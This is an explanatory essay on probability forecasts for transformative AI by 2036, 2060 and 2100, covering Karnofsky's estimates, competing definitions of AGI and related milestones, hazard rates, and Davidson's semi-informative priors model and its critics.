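# The probability of transformative AI by 2036, 2060 and 2100

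## The three estimates and what counts as transformative AI

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when, or whether, anyone will build it, so forecasters estimate the probability that it will exist by a given year. Some start from how long comparable inventions took. Others extrapolate economic growth, the price of computation or the measured abilities of AI systems, and still others ask researchers and experienced forecasters for their opinions.

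In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose funding includes work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The essay is part of a series summarising hundreds of pages of technical reports, several of them, as he points out, by his own organisation. In the opening piece, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he writes that the year transformative AI arrives is probably the number he would most value a good estimate of.

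The date 2036 is older than the other two. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave TAI at least a 10% chance within 20 years. He considered that figure moderately stable and was highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 1% or more. His view came largely from undocumented conversations, many with a few technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that without this view, AI risk would probably still have been one of the funder's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it so high.

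In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained how the estimate would affect the organisation's funding. A plausible case for TAI within 10 to 20 years, with a probability in the tens of per cent, would shift money to AI from other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), and would increase funding for existential risks as a group. It would also justify more specific bets, because the funder could guess which institutions and kinds of AI model would matter. If TAI had looked plausible only in 40 to 80 years, she would have expected a shift towards slow investments, such as work with high-school students. She acknowledged that the choice of 2036 was somewhat arbitrary.

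Karnofsky uses the 2100 figure to argue that this may be the most important century in history. If TAI is developed, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these two minimums by the two-thirds chance of TAI by 2100 gives one sixth, or about 17%. He claims 15% to 30%, depending on what "most important" means.

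### Reading the figures

Each of the three numbers is a cumulative probability, the chance that transformative AI has arrived by the end of the stated year, so it can't be lower for a later year than for an earlier one. People in the field call a full set of these probabilities, one for every year, a timeline. The median year is when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which for Karnofsky is 2060.

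A median year quoted alone is easy to mistake for a prediction that the event will happen then, and it makes the forecast sound much more precise than it is. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

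The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It shows what a forecaster thinks of a stretch of time taken by itself, which cumulative figures hide. Write F(a) for the cumulative probability at year a. If the hazard h stays constant between years a and b, then

(1 − h)^(b − a) = (1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a)).

If "more than 10%" is treated as exactly 10%, the chance of no TAI is 100% in 2021, 90% in 2036, 50% in 2060 and 33% in 2100. Let h be the chance that TAI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, and assume h is constant within each period. For 2021 to 2036, (1 − h)^15 = 0.9, so h = 0.7%. The same calculation gives the rates for 2036 to 2060 and 2060 to 2100.

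| Period | Years | Chance of TAI in the period, if none before | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | 15 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 2036–2060 | 24 | 44% | 2.4% |
| 2060–2100 | 40 | 33% | 1.0% |

On these figures, TAI is therefore more than three times as likely to arrive in a given year between 2036 and 2060 as in a given year before 2036, and the yearly chance drops by more than half after 2060 if TAI has not arrived by then. If the yearly chance stayed at its 2036–2060 level, the probability of TAI by 2100 would be 81% instead of 67%.

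The early rise in the hazard is less certain than it looks, because "more than 10%" is only a lower bound. A constant hazard of about 1.8% a year from 2021 would also give 50% by 2060, with 23% by 2036. If "more than 10%" means something in the low twenties, there is no rise to explain. The fall after 2060 does not depend on this reading. It makes sense if the difficulty of the problem is unknown, because each decade of failure is a reason to think the problem harder and to lower the chance of success in the next decade.

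Hazard rates can also be used to calculate how a forecast changes as time passes. Suppose someone in 2021 estimated a 10% chance of TAI within 15 years, with a constant hazard rate. If five years passed without TAI and they learned nothing else, their estimate for the remaining ten years to 2036 would be about 7%. In practice, people have learned a great deal since 2021, and the new evidence can easily outweigh this small drop from the passage of time.

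A prior is the probability one assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. Karnofsky speaks of the "burden of proof" and gives the example of a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google. Hardly any start-ups become the next Google, so the prior is tiny, and only strong evidence about her particular company could raise it much. He considers whether a claim about TAI this century faces a burden that large and concludes that it does not.

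The start-up example takes an outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases. An inside view uses a model of how the particular case unfolds, for instance by listing the steps to TAI and estimating the time for each. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* credits the distinction to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and illustrates the outside view with an imaginary person who went into isolation when AI research began. Once a year, this person heard how many researchers and how much computation the field had used, and that it had not yet succeeded. Any probability this person could reasonably hold is an outside-view estimate, which knowledge of actual AI systems may then raise or lower. An inside view uses more information but may be wrong about which steps matter. An outside view avoids that mistake but depends heavily on which cases one counts as similar.

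### The events that forecasters date

All of this presupposes an agreed event, and there is none. In 2021 Karnofsky defined TAI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". That leaves a great deal to judgement. His 2016 essay had offered two definitions. On the rough one, TAI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one is a list, and AI qualifies by meeting any item on it:

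- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

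Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Readers have tended to picture a much smaller change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far more modest. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and on these the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* reports similar confusion among specialists, some of whom mean change on the scale of electricity and others change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A forecast of electricity-scale change is therefore little help in estimating the probability of the event Karnofsky describes.

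Karnofsky introduced PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", to have something more definite to forecast. PASTA is AI, either one system or several together, that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. It may be narrower than human ability as a whole, since the definition doesn't require an AI that can teach a class or run a restaurant.

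The reason to expect this to transform the world is a feedback loop, which is not part of the definition. New ideas lead to more and better AI systems, which produce more ideas, and so on. Karnofsky argues that today's AI does not set off this loop because people still have to do part of the work and their number grows slowly. The words "essentially all" therefore matter. In a simple case where research steps must follow one another and AI does nine tenths of the work instantly, the remaining human tenth limits the speed-up to a factor of ten. If AI does half the work, the limit is a factor of two.

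Cotra defines TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy was doubling about every 25 years when she spoke, so under TAI it would double every two and a half years. That is growth of about 32% a year, just over the 30% threshold that economists in this debate use for explosive growth.

Ord's threshold is lower on that scale. It is the point at which civilisation changes dramatically, for example when AI could take over from humanity if its aims were misaligned (at odds with human ones), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. A doubling is well short of a tenfold increase, and in the simple picture of research above it requires automating only half the work. Ord's own probabilities, though, are for a stricter condition that combines two of these: AI powerful enough to take over if misaligned,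 and a doubled rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for this is 2038.

The remaining milestones compare machines with people. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast dated events, has two well-known questions of this kind, each defined by a list of tasks. A "weakly general" AI is a single system that can pass a fairly lenient Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), solve a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, score at the 75th percentile on the math section of the American SAT exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The "first general" AI must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on two benchmarks, one covering many academic subjects and the other programming.

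Surveys of AI researchers ask about HLMI, which they have defined in at least three ways. In a survey that Karnofsky cited in 2016, "high-level machine intelligence" could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, uses "human-level" instead and requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers, has the most demanding definition. It requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) keeps that wording and tells respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The 2019 survey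 used the 90% definition for a new sample and the "every task" definition for people who had answered the earlier survey.

A separate question in the same series covers full automation of labour, the point at which all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to fill every occupation. By these definitions, full automation should arrive with HLMI or soon after. The respondents put it decades later, and this inconsistency affects how far their answers can be trusted.

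Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled meaning either. Davidson defines it as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. His full report, Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, adds that AGI could be a single agent or a group of narrower systems working together. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its standing panel of experts about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

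The comparisons with people come first, roughly from easier to harder, followed by the events that concern research or the wider world.

| Event | Standard | Range of work |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Four set tests, one system | Conversation, puzzles, school mathematics, a video game |
| HLMI (2019 wording) | Better than the median paid worker | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks |
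| First general AI (Metaculus) | Four harder tests, one system | Conversation, academic questions, programming, assembly by robot |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| AGI (Davidson) | As good as any human, at no greater cost | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| HLMI (2016 and 2023 wording) | Better and cheaper than human workers | Every task, physical ones included |
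| Full automation of labour | Fully automatable | Every occupation |
| PASTA | Automates essentially all of it | Human activities that speed up science and technology |
| TAI (Ord's distribution) | Could take over if misaligned; progress doubles | Science and technology |
| TAI (Cotra) | Growth ten times faster | The world economy |

Only some of these steps follow logically. HLMI in the "every task" sense implies the 2019 version and both kinds of AGI, because machines that beat people at everything also beat them at most things and at all desk work. There is no strict order between the two kinds of AGI. Davidson sets a higher standard of performance if "any human" includes the best one, but he also limits the cost and allows a few exceptions. His AGI doesn't imply the "first general" system on Metaculus either, because a program that excels at thinking may be unable to assemble a model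 car, as Metaculus requires.

PASTA does not fit on the ladder. Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* observes that HLMI would include PASTA, since the tasks that advance science are among the tasks people do, and says the same of AGI. That seems right for theory and software, but chemistry and medicine require physical experiments, and AI that can only think would need robots or a great many people to run them. The reverse does not hold, because PASTA could exist while AI remained poor at much ordinary work.

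### Capability, deployment and effects

Some of these definitions concern what AI can do, and others concern what happens to the world once people use it. HLMI, AGI and PASTA are capabilities, so a company could in principle have such a system in its laboratory before anyone outside used it. Karnofsky's rough definition of 2016 concerns an effect, which people could confirm only once the transition was far enough along to compare with the industrial revolution. Cotra's definition falls in between, because it measures a capability by its hypothetical effect. She imagines dropping a model into today's world, with copies at work everywhere, and asks whether the economy would then double within a few years.

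Her calculation estimates the year in which it becomes affordable to run the computation that would train such a model. She uses this as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI, but notes that it could err in either direction. TAI could come earlier if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before any one model could do it alone, or later if developers could afford the computation but still lacked the data and training environments.

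AI has to be deployed before its capabilities have an effect. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls the delay the "diffusion gap", defined as the time from AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that *does* even half of them. During that time, developers have to release the system, firms have to adapt it to their work, and regulators have to allow it. People disagree about how long this would take. A very capable AI might do much of the adapting itself, but laws and professional rules would not necessarily change any faster because AI had improved.

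A delay of this kind lowers the probabilities for near dates far more than those for distant ones. Suppose Karnofsky's three figures describe a capability whose effects on the world always follow ten years later. With the hazard rates calculated above, the chance of those effects is about 3% by 2036, 36% by 2060 and 63% by 2100. The delay cuts the 2036 figure, on which the funder relied in setting its priorities, by about two thirds but hardly changes the 2100 figure.

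### The definitions applied to the systems of late 2026

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 pass many exams written for human experts. They still often fail at long projects where instructions are vague, information is missing and an early mistake spoils work done days later. Whether these systems already count as "general" depends on the definition.

They come closest to Metaculus's weakly general AI, because three of its four items are scored tests. They do not meet the "every task" version of HLMI, which includes physical work. Much of the research that PASTA would automate resembles exam questions, such as proving a stated lemma or writing a program to a specification. But research also requires choosing a problem worth a year's work and noticing when a beautiful result comes from a faulty instrument. As long as people must do those parts, the bottleneck in Karnofsky's argument remains,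 though it may limit progress much less than before.

Whether present systems count as AGI depends on what counts as a task. They can do a large share of cognitive tasks if a task is a question or an afternoon's assignment, but they fall well short of "virtually any" if running a two-year project is also a task. Early in 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that frontier AI already deserves the name AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is open to debate. He compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see from the valley. The term is useful for planning from a distance, but much less useful once AGI is so close that nobody can tell whether it has been reached.

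It is easier to tell whether TAI has arrived under the definitions based on its effects. World output still grows by a few per cent a year, not 30%, and half of humanity has not become unemployable, so TAI in Cotra's and Ord's senses has not visibly arrived. But growth figures would look much the same in the first months after a laboratory built a system that met the definition of PASTA.

Karnofsky warned in 2021 against using exams to gauge AI progress. He wrote that it would be convenient if AI passed a fourth-grade science test, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-worthy work, because people could then predict well in advance when a full AI scientist would arrive. He doubted that progress would be so orderly, and one of his fears was that AI might match a fourth-grader only at the very end. Nearly the opposite has happened, with AI passing exams early but lagging at the work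 those exams qualify people to do. He was still right that exam scores do not show how far away PASTA is.

### Why a date for one event is not a date for another

HLMI includes PASTA, so PASTA must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2060 therefore has to give PASTA at least 50%. A 50% chance of PASTA by 2060 implies only that the chance of HLMI by then is no higher than 50%.

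Karnofsky himself does not always separate TAI from similar milestones. He reads the survey by Grace and colleagues as giving HLMI about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, and remarks that these match his figures for TAI. But the events differ. Respondents who think machines have an even chance of beating people at *every* task by 2060 should think automated science is more likely than that by the same date. Taken at face value, the survey therefore implies higher probabilities of TAI than Karnofsky's. In a footnote to his essay on the burden of proof, he points out that Davidson's probabilities are for AGI and that those for TAI could be higher, but in another footnote to the same essay he treats AGI and TAI as close enough to use interchangeably.

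The rule also helps to tell a real disagreement from a difference in definitions. Ord quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose median is 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. Kokotajlo's 2030 is for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Learning a job is a cognitive task, so Kokotajlo's event more or less includes Patel's, yet his date is earlier. The two must therefore disagree about the pace of progress. The eight-year gap between Kokotajlo's 2030 and Ord's 2038 is harder to interpret, because Ord's event includes a doubling of the world's rate of scientific and technological progress. Part of the gap may be the time a capable system needs to change how science is done, and we can't tell from the two dates alone how large that part is.

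## Setting a prior from the length and effort of the search

Tom Davidson estimated what probability of AGI someone could reasonably assign if they knew nothing about how AI systems work. He based his estimate on little more than how long people have been trying to build AGI, how hard they have tried, and how often ambitious research of this kind succeeds. Coefficient Giving published his report in March 2021, and Karnofsky used its figures to test whether his own were too high.

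### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson begins with a puzzle from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: if all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for tomorrow. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. Without the imaginary days the fraction would be 100%, which is far too confident after only three days.

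For AGI, each year is a trial that may succeed or fail. Most people date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and 64 failures. The rule puts the chance of success in 2021 at 1/66. The chance that all 16 years up to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036. The same calculation gives 38% by 2060 and 55% by 2100.

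The rule reaches those figures, which many people would find believable, from an implausible starting point. In 1956, with no failures yet to count, it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and we could have known that without observing 64 years of failure. Because the rule's estimate starts far too high, it is still too high after those failures have lowered it. The estimate also depends on the length chosen for a trial. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first decade rises from 91% to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed.

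Davidson finds the same mistake in the popular rule of thumb that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. We don't expect a month-old building to last only one more month, because we know that buildings last longer than that.

### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps the fixed but unknown chance of success and changes what the observer believes at the outset. His version has four inputs:

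- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. The more there are, the more slowly it falls.
- The start date determines how many failures count.
- The definition of a trial may be a year, or some amount of research or computation.

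After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n/v). Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is one half and v is 1. If v stays at 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

This follows from the same cancelling of fractions as in the sunrise calculation. Davidson's preferred value of f is 1/300. With one virtual success, that is like having watched 300 imaginary years before 1956 and seen AGI arrive in one of them. Adding the 64 real failures gives

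16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 = 4.2%

for 2036. For 2060 the result is 40/403, or about 10%, and for 2100 it is 80/443, or 18%.

The table gives the formula's results for several first-trial probabilities. The first half is based on failure up to the end of 2020, and the second half on the assumption that there is still no AGI at the end of 2026. The 2036 figures in the first half match those in Davidson's report.

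| First-trial probability | By 2036 (none by 2020) | By 2060 | By 2100 | By 2036 (none by 2026) | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 38% | 55% | 12% | 32% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 26% | 41% | 8% | 22% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 20% | 33% | 5.6% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 10% | 18% | 2.6% | 8% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 7% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 6.5% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, six more years of failure, from 2020 to 2026, cut the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Nearly all of that drop comes from having ten years left instead of 16. The chance of success in the next year falls only from 1/364 to 1/370, so someone who started with this prior has learned almost nothing since 2020 about how hard the problem is.

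Decades of failure to build AGI rule out very high probabilities but barely lower small ones, so they don't by themselves support the familiar objection that AGI can't be close because people have tried for so long. If f is 1/1000, the chance of success over 16 years is 1.6% before any failures and 1.5% after 64 failures. The low estimate comes almost entirely from the choice of f. With one virtual success, 64 failed years bring the calendar-year estimate for 2036 down to 20% or less, however easy AGI looked in 1956. Davidson concludes that a probability much below 5% has to come from a belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or from evidence his method leaves out.

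The number of virtual successes makes little difference within a reasonable range. Suppose someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/150, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which seems far too large a drop because 50 failures were never very surprising. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, choosing 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 2036 probability from 4.2% to 3.6%.

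The start date has only a modest effect on the 2036 probability if early years count for less than modern ones. People have wanted to automate their work since antiquity, and counting every year from 5000 BC equally as a failure would lower the probability to 0.2%. But very little technological progress happened in a Bronze Age year. When Davidson weights earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability is about 3%. Starting as late as 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, gives 4.8%.

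### Where the 1/300 comes from

The remaining input is the first-trial probability, and even Davidson's preferred range for it, 1/1000 to 1/100, spans a factor of ten. He estimates this probability from four groups of cases, called reference classes.

The reference class he trusts most consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because a list of successes overstates the odds, he lowers them and suggests a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of work, which corresponds to 1/300. His optimistic reading, 50% within 50 years, corresponds to 1/50. He sets a floor of 1/3000 because he thinks it unreasonable to give a well-funded field less than a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in a century.

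Two other reference classes give upper limits on the first-trial probability. Davidson counts about ten technologies that researchers were working on in 2020 and that could transform society. It would be odd to expect most of them to arrive soon, and he expects fewer than one every 20 years, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/100. The second class is inventions that changed work and society as much as AGI might, of which there have been very few. Assuming there have been two, and allowing for faster technological progress today, he gets an upper limit of 1/130.

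The last class is famous mathematical conjectures, where an open problem has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. This class has the best data of the four, but he considers it the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and says someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. If he had to name a figure, he would say about 1/300, "perhaps higher".

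A summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. This seems to be a mistake, since 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 given a first-trial probability of 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a 15% chance by 2036.

### Counting research and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort. Perhaps ten people worked on AI in 1956, and by one count 22,400 published research in the field in 2019. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI to date.

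Davidson measures increases in research as percentages because he doesn't know, even to within a factor of a thousand, how much research AGI requires. This also fits a standard economic model, in which technology A improves at the rate δLA^φ. Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones. If φ is below 1, which the record of twentieth-century research supports, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total research done so far. Each 1% increase in R then improves the technology by a constant percentage, and Davidson assumes that equal percentage improvements have an equal chance of producing AGI.

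To keep the new count comparable with the old one, he supposes that research in a typical field grows at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. In a field growing at that rate, counting research and counting years should give the same answer. AI research has grown at about 11% a year, judging by the number of papers, so each calendar year brings about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. Counted in typical years, the 64 years to 2020 amount to 159 failures and the 16 years to 2036 to 40 further attempts:

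40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8%.

The additional failures lower the chance of success per attempt, from 1/364 to 1/459, but the additional attempts more than make up for it.

In the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert between computation and research, Davidson uses an OpenAI study, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. A 44-fold saving is about five and a half doublings, so he counts five doublings of computation as equal to one doubling of research.

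The computation used in the largest training run doubled about 59 times between 1956, starting from one dollar's worth, and 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. Davidson converts this to about 193 failed calendar-year attempts. He expects computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036. If the largest run then costs $100 million, there will have been 11 more doublings, equivalent to about 37 more attempts, and the chance of AGI is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, there will have been 21 more doublings, equivalent to about 69 more attempts, and the chance is 12%. He raises his central figure for this definition to 15% by averaging in other versions, which use estimates of the computation performed by the human brain and by evolution. Some of these versions start counting only recently, so they include few failures to lower the probability.

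Davidson then combines the three definitions. His central case gives each a starting weight of 30% and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The weights then shift toward the views under which 64 years of failure was more likely. For example, three observers with equal initial weight and first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 would have put the chance of failure up to 2020 at 12%, 61% and 94%. Updating on that failure changes their weights from a third each to 7%, 36% and 56%, which lowers the combined probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

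| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
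| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Measuring effort more carefully, instead of counting calendar years, raises the probability for 2036 from 4.2% to 8%, but raises the one for 2100 only from 18% to 20%. The later figure changes less because Davidson expects the surge in effort to end. In his central case, the growth of AI research drops after 2036 from 11% to about 4% a year, and spending on the largest training run levels off at $1 billion. According to Epoch AI, the central probability reaches 10% around 2044 and is still below 50% in 2100.

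Davidson also calculated a figure for readers who were sure in 2021 that AGI was at least five years away. If none had arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The lower figure is now the better starting point for anyone who agrees that 2025 ended without AGI as he defined it, although it still relies on his 2020 forecasts of research and spending.

Karnofsky's probabilities are higher than Davidson's at all three dates. Davidson's central figures imply a hazard rate that falls from about 0.5% a year before 2036 to 0.2% a year between 2036 and 2060, while Karnofsky's hazard rate more than triples in 2036 if his "more than 10%" means exactly 10%. Counting trials can't easily produce such a rise, because each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed, and only a new surge of effort could offset this. Expecting AGI in the middle of the century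 in particular requires a reason based on how AI is developing.

### What the reviewers objected to

The first-trial probability is literally the chance that the Dartmouth generation would build AGI within a year. That chance was nil, yet the model makes the first year of effort the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. Davidson accepts that his early probabilities are too high. His actual assumption is the chance of success over a long period, such as 25% in the first century, which stays the same whether one divides the century into years or months.

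He also tests a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success almost impossible. If the chance for the first century stays at 25%, the 2036 figure rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because some of the probability removed from the early decades moves to the years after 2020.

This result assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. Someone who thinks three independent achievements are missing, and gives each Laplace's 20% chance by 2036, should put the chance of all three by then at 0.8%. The chance would rise to 22% by 2120. The choice between these estimates depends on how much of the work remains, which is the kind of evidence Davidson excludes.

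In his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who were among the report's academic reviewers, Davidson grants that AI research doesn't resemble a series of identical trials. He argues that the results depend mainly on the inputs, and that another reasonable distribution with the same inputs would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two. He admits that his argument for this isn't conclusive.

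Another reviewer wanted more attention to how the odds would change along the way, for example after a breakthrough, the rise of a government hostile to AI research, or an attack by one country to stop a rival from getting AGI first. The reviewer also suspected that ten clever people asked for relevant factors would come up with many that the report lacks. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out considerations nobody had thought of, and said that readers should treat it as one perspective among several.

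The choice of reference classes is open to the same complaint. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would produce a far lower first-trial probability. Davidson answers that no serious scientific field has alchemy as a central aim, that people have tried alchemy for much longer, and that the human brain shows general intelligence to be physically possible. Those are good reasons to give AI a higher probability than alchemy, but we can't use them to choose between 1/100 and 1/1000. That choice alone moves the calendar-year figure for 2036 from 9% to 1.5%. A better test, which Davidson proposes but did not carry out, would be to collect the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter most and see how well the method would have predicted them.

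The reviewer who raised the missing factors also objected, more fundamentally, to expressing such ignorance as a single probability. You would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin you know is fair and for one you know nothing about, yet you might reasonably bet on them differently. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted probabilities and to choose the action you would regret least if the worst of them proved right.

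Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and gave an example to show what the alternative would change. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted views, four hold that AGI is far off and one that it is near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, so someone who maximises expected value does not invest. But the maximum regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone who minimises maximum regret invests, given the same evidence and weights. A funder that looks only at the central 8% misses the disagreement behind it, which is one reason to consider Davidson's range of 1% to 18% as well.

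### The prior against the most important century

Some people are doubtful because they find it suspicious that anyone should happen to live in the century that matters most, a reason that has little to do with the record of AI research. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a person might live at any of a great many times and only one can be the most influential, so anyone who claims to live at that time needs very strong evidence.

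Karnofsky says that this comes close to his own greatest past hesitation, and he estimates the prior it implies. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and the prior for any one of them is between 1/1,000 and 1/100,000. Karnofsky also thinks that civilisation could last for billions of years, which would mean tens of millions of centuries and a prior below one in ten million.

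A prior this small would also limit the probability of transformative AI (TAI). Karnofsky argues from TAI to the most important century in two further steps, each with a probability of at least 50%. By his reasoning, the probability that this century is the most important is therefore at least a quarter of the probability of TAI. If this century had only a 1/1,000 chance of being the most important, the probability of TAI by 2100 could be at most 0.4%.

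Karnofsky replies that the centuries are not interchangeable. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the very first people, and the earliest centuries are much more likely than average to shape what follows. For most of the past, there were few people and hardly any cumulative technological progress, and civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that our descendants will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 1/1,000 for each.

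He acknowledges that this is still about 100 times lower than the 15% to 30% he claims, though the exact gap is 150 to 300 times. To narrow it, he points to unusual features of the present, including rapid recent economic growth, which he believes can't continue for more than about another 80 centuries. But this reduces the number of rival centuries only to around 80, and the twentieth century also had rapid growth, as the twenty-second may.

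The fact that people have only recently begun trying to build AGI raises the probability much more. Davidson's central estimate, which uses no evidence about what AI systems can do, gives a 20% chance of success by 2100. Multiplying this by Karnofsky's two steps of 50% gives 5%, which is 50 times the prior of 1/1,000 and a third of the lower end of Karnofsky's claim. The two 50% figures are his own judgements, and a sceptic could cut them sharply, but that argument would be about what AGI would do to the world and would depend little on the number of centuries in history.

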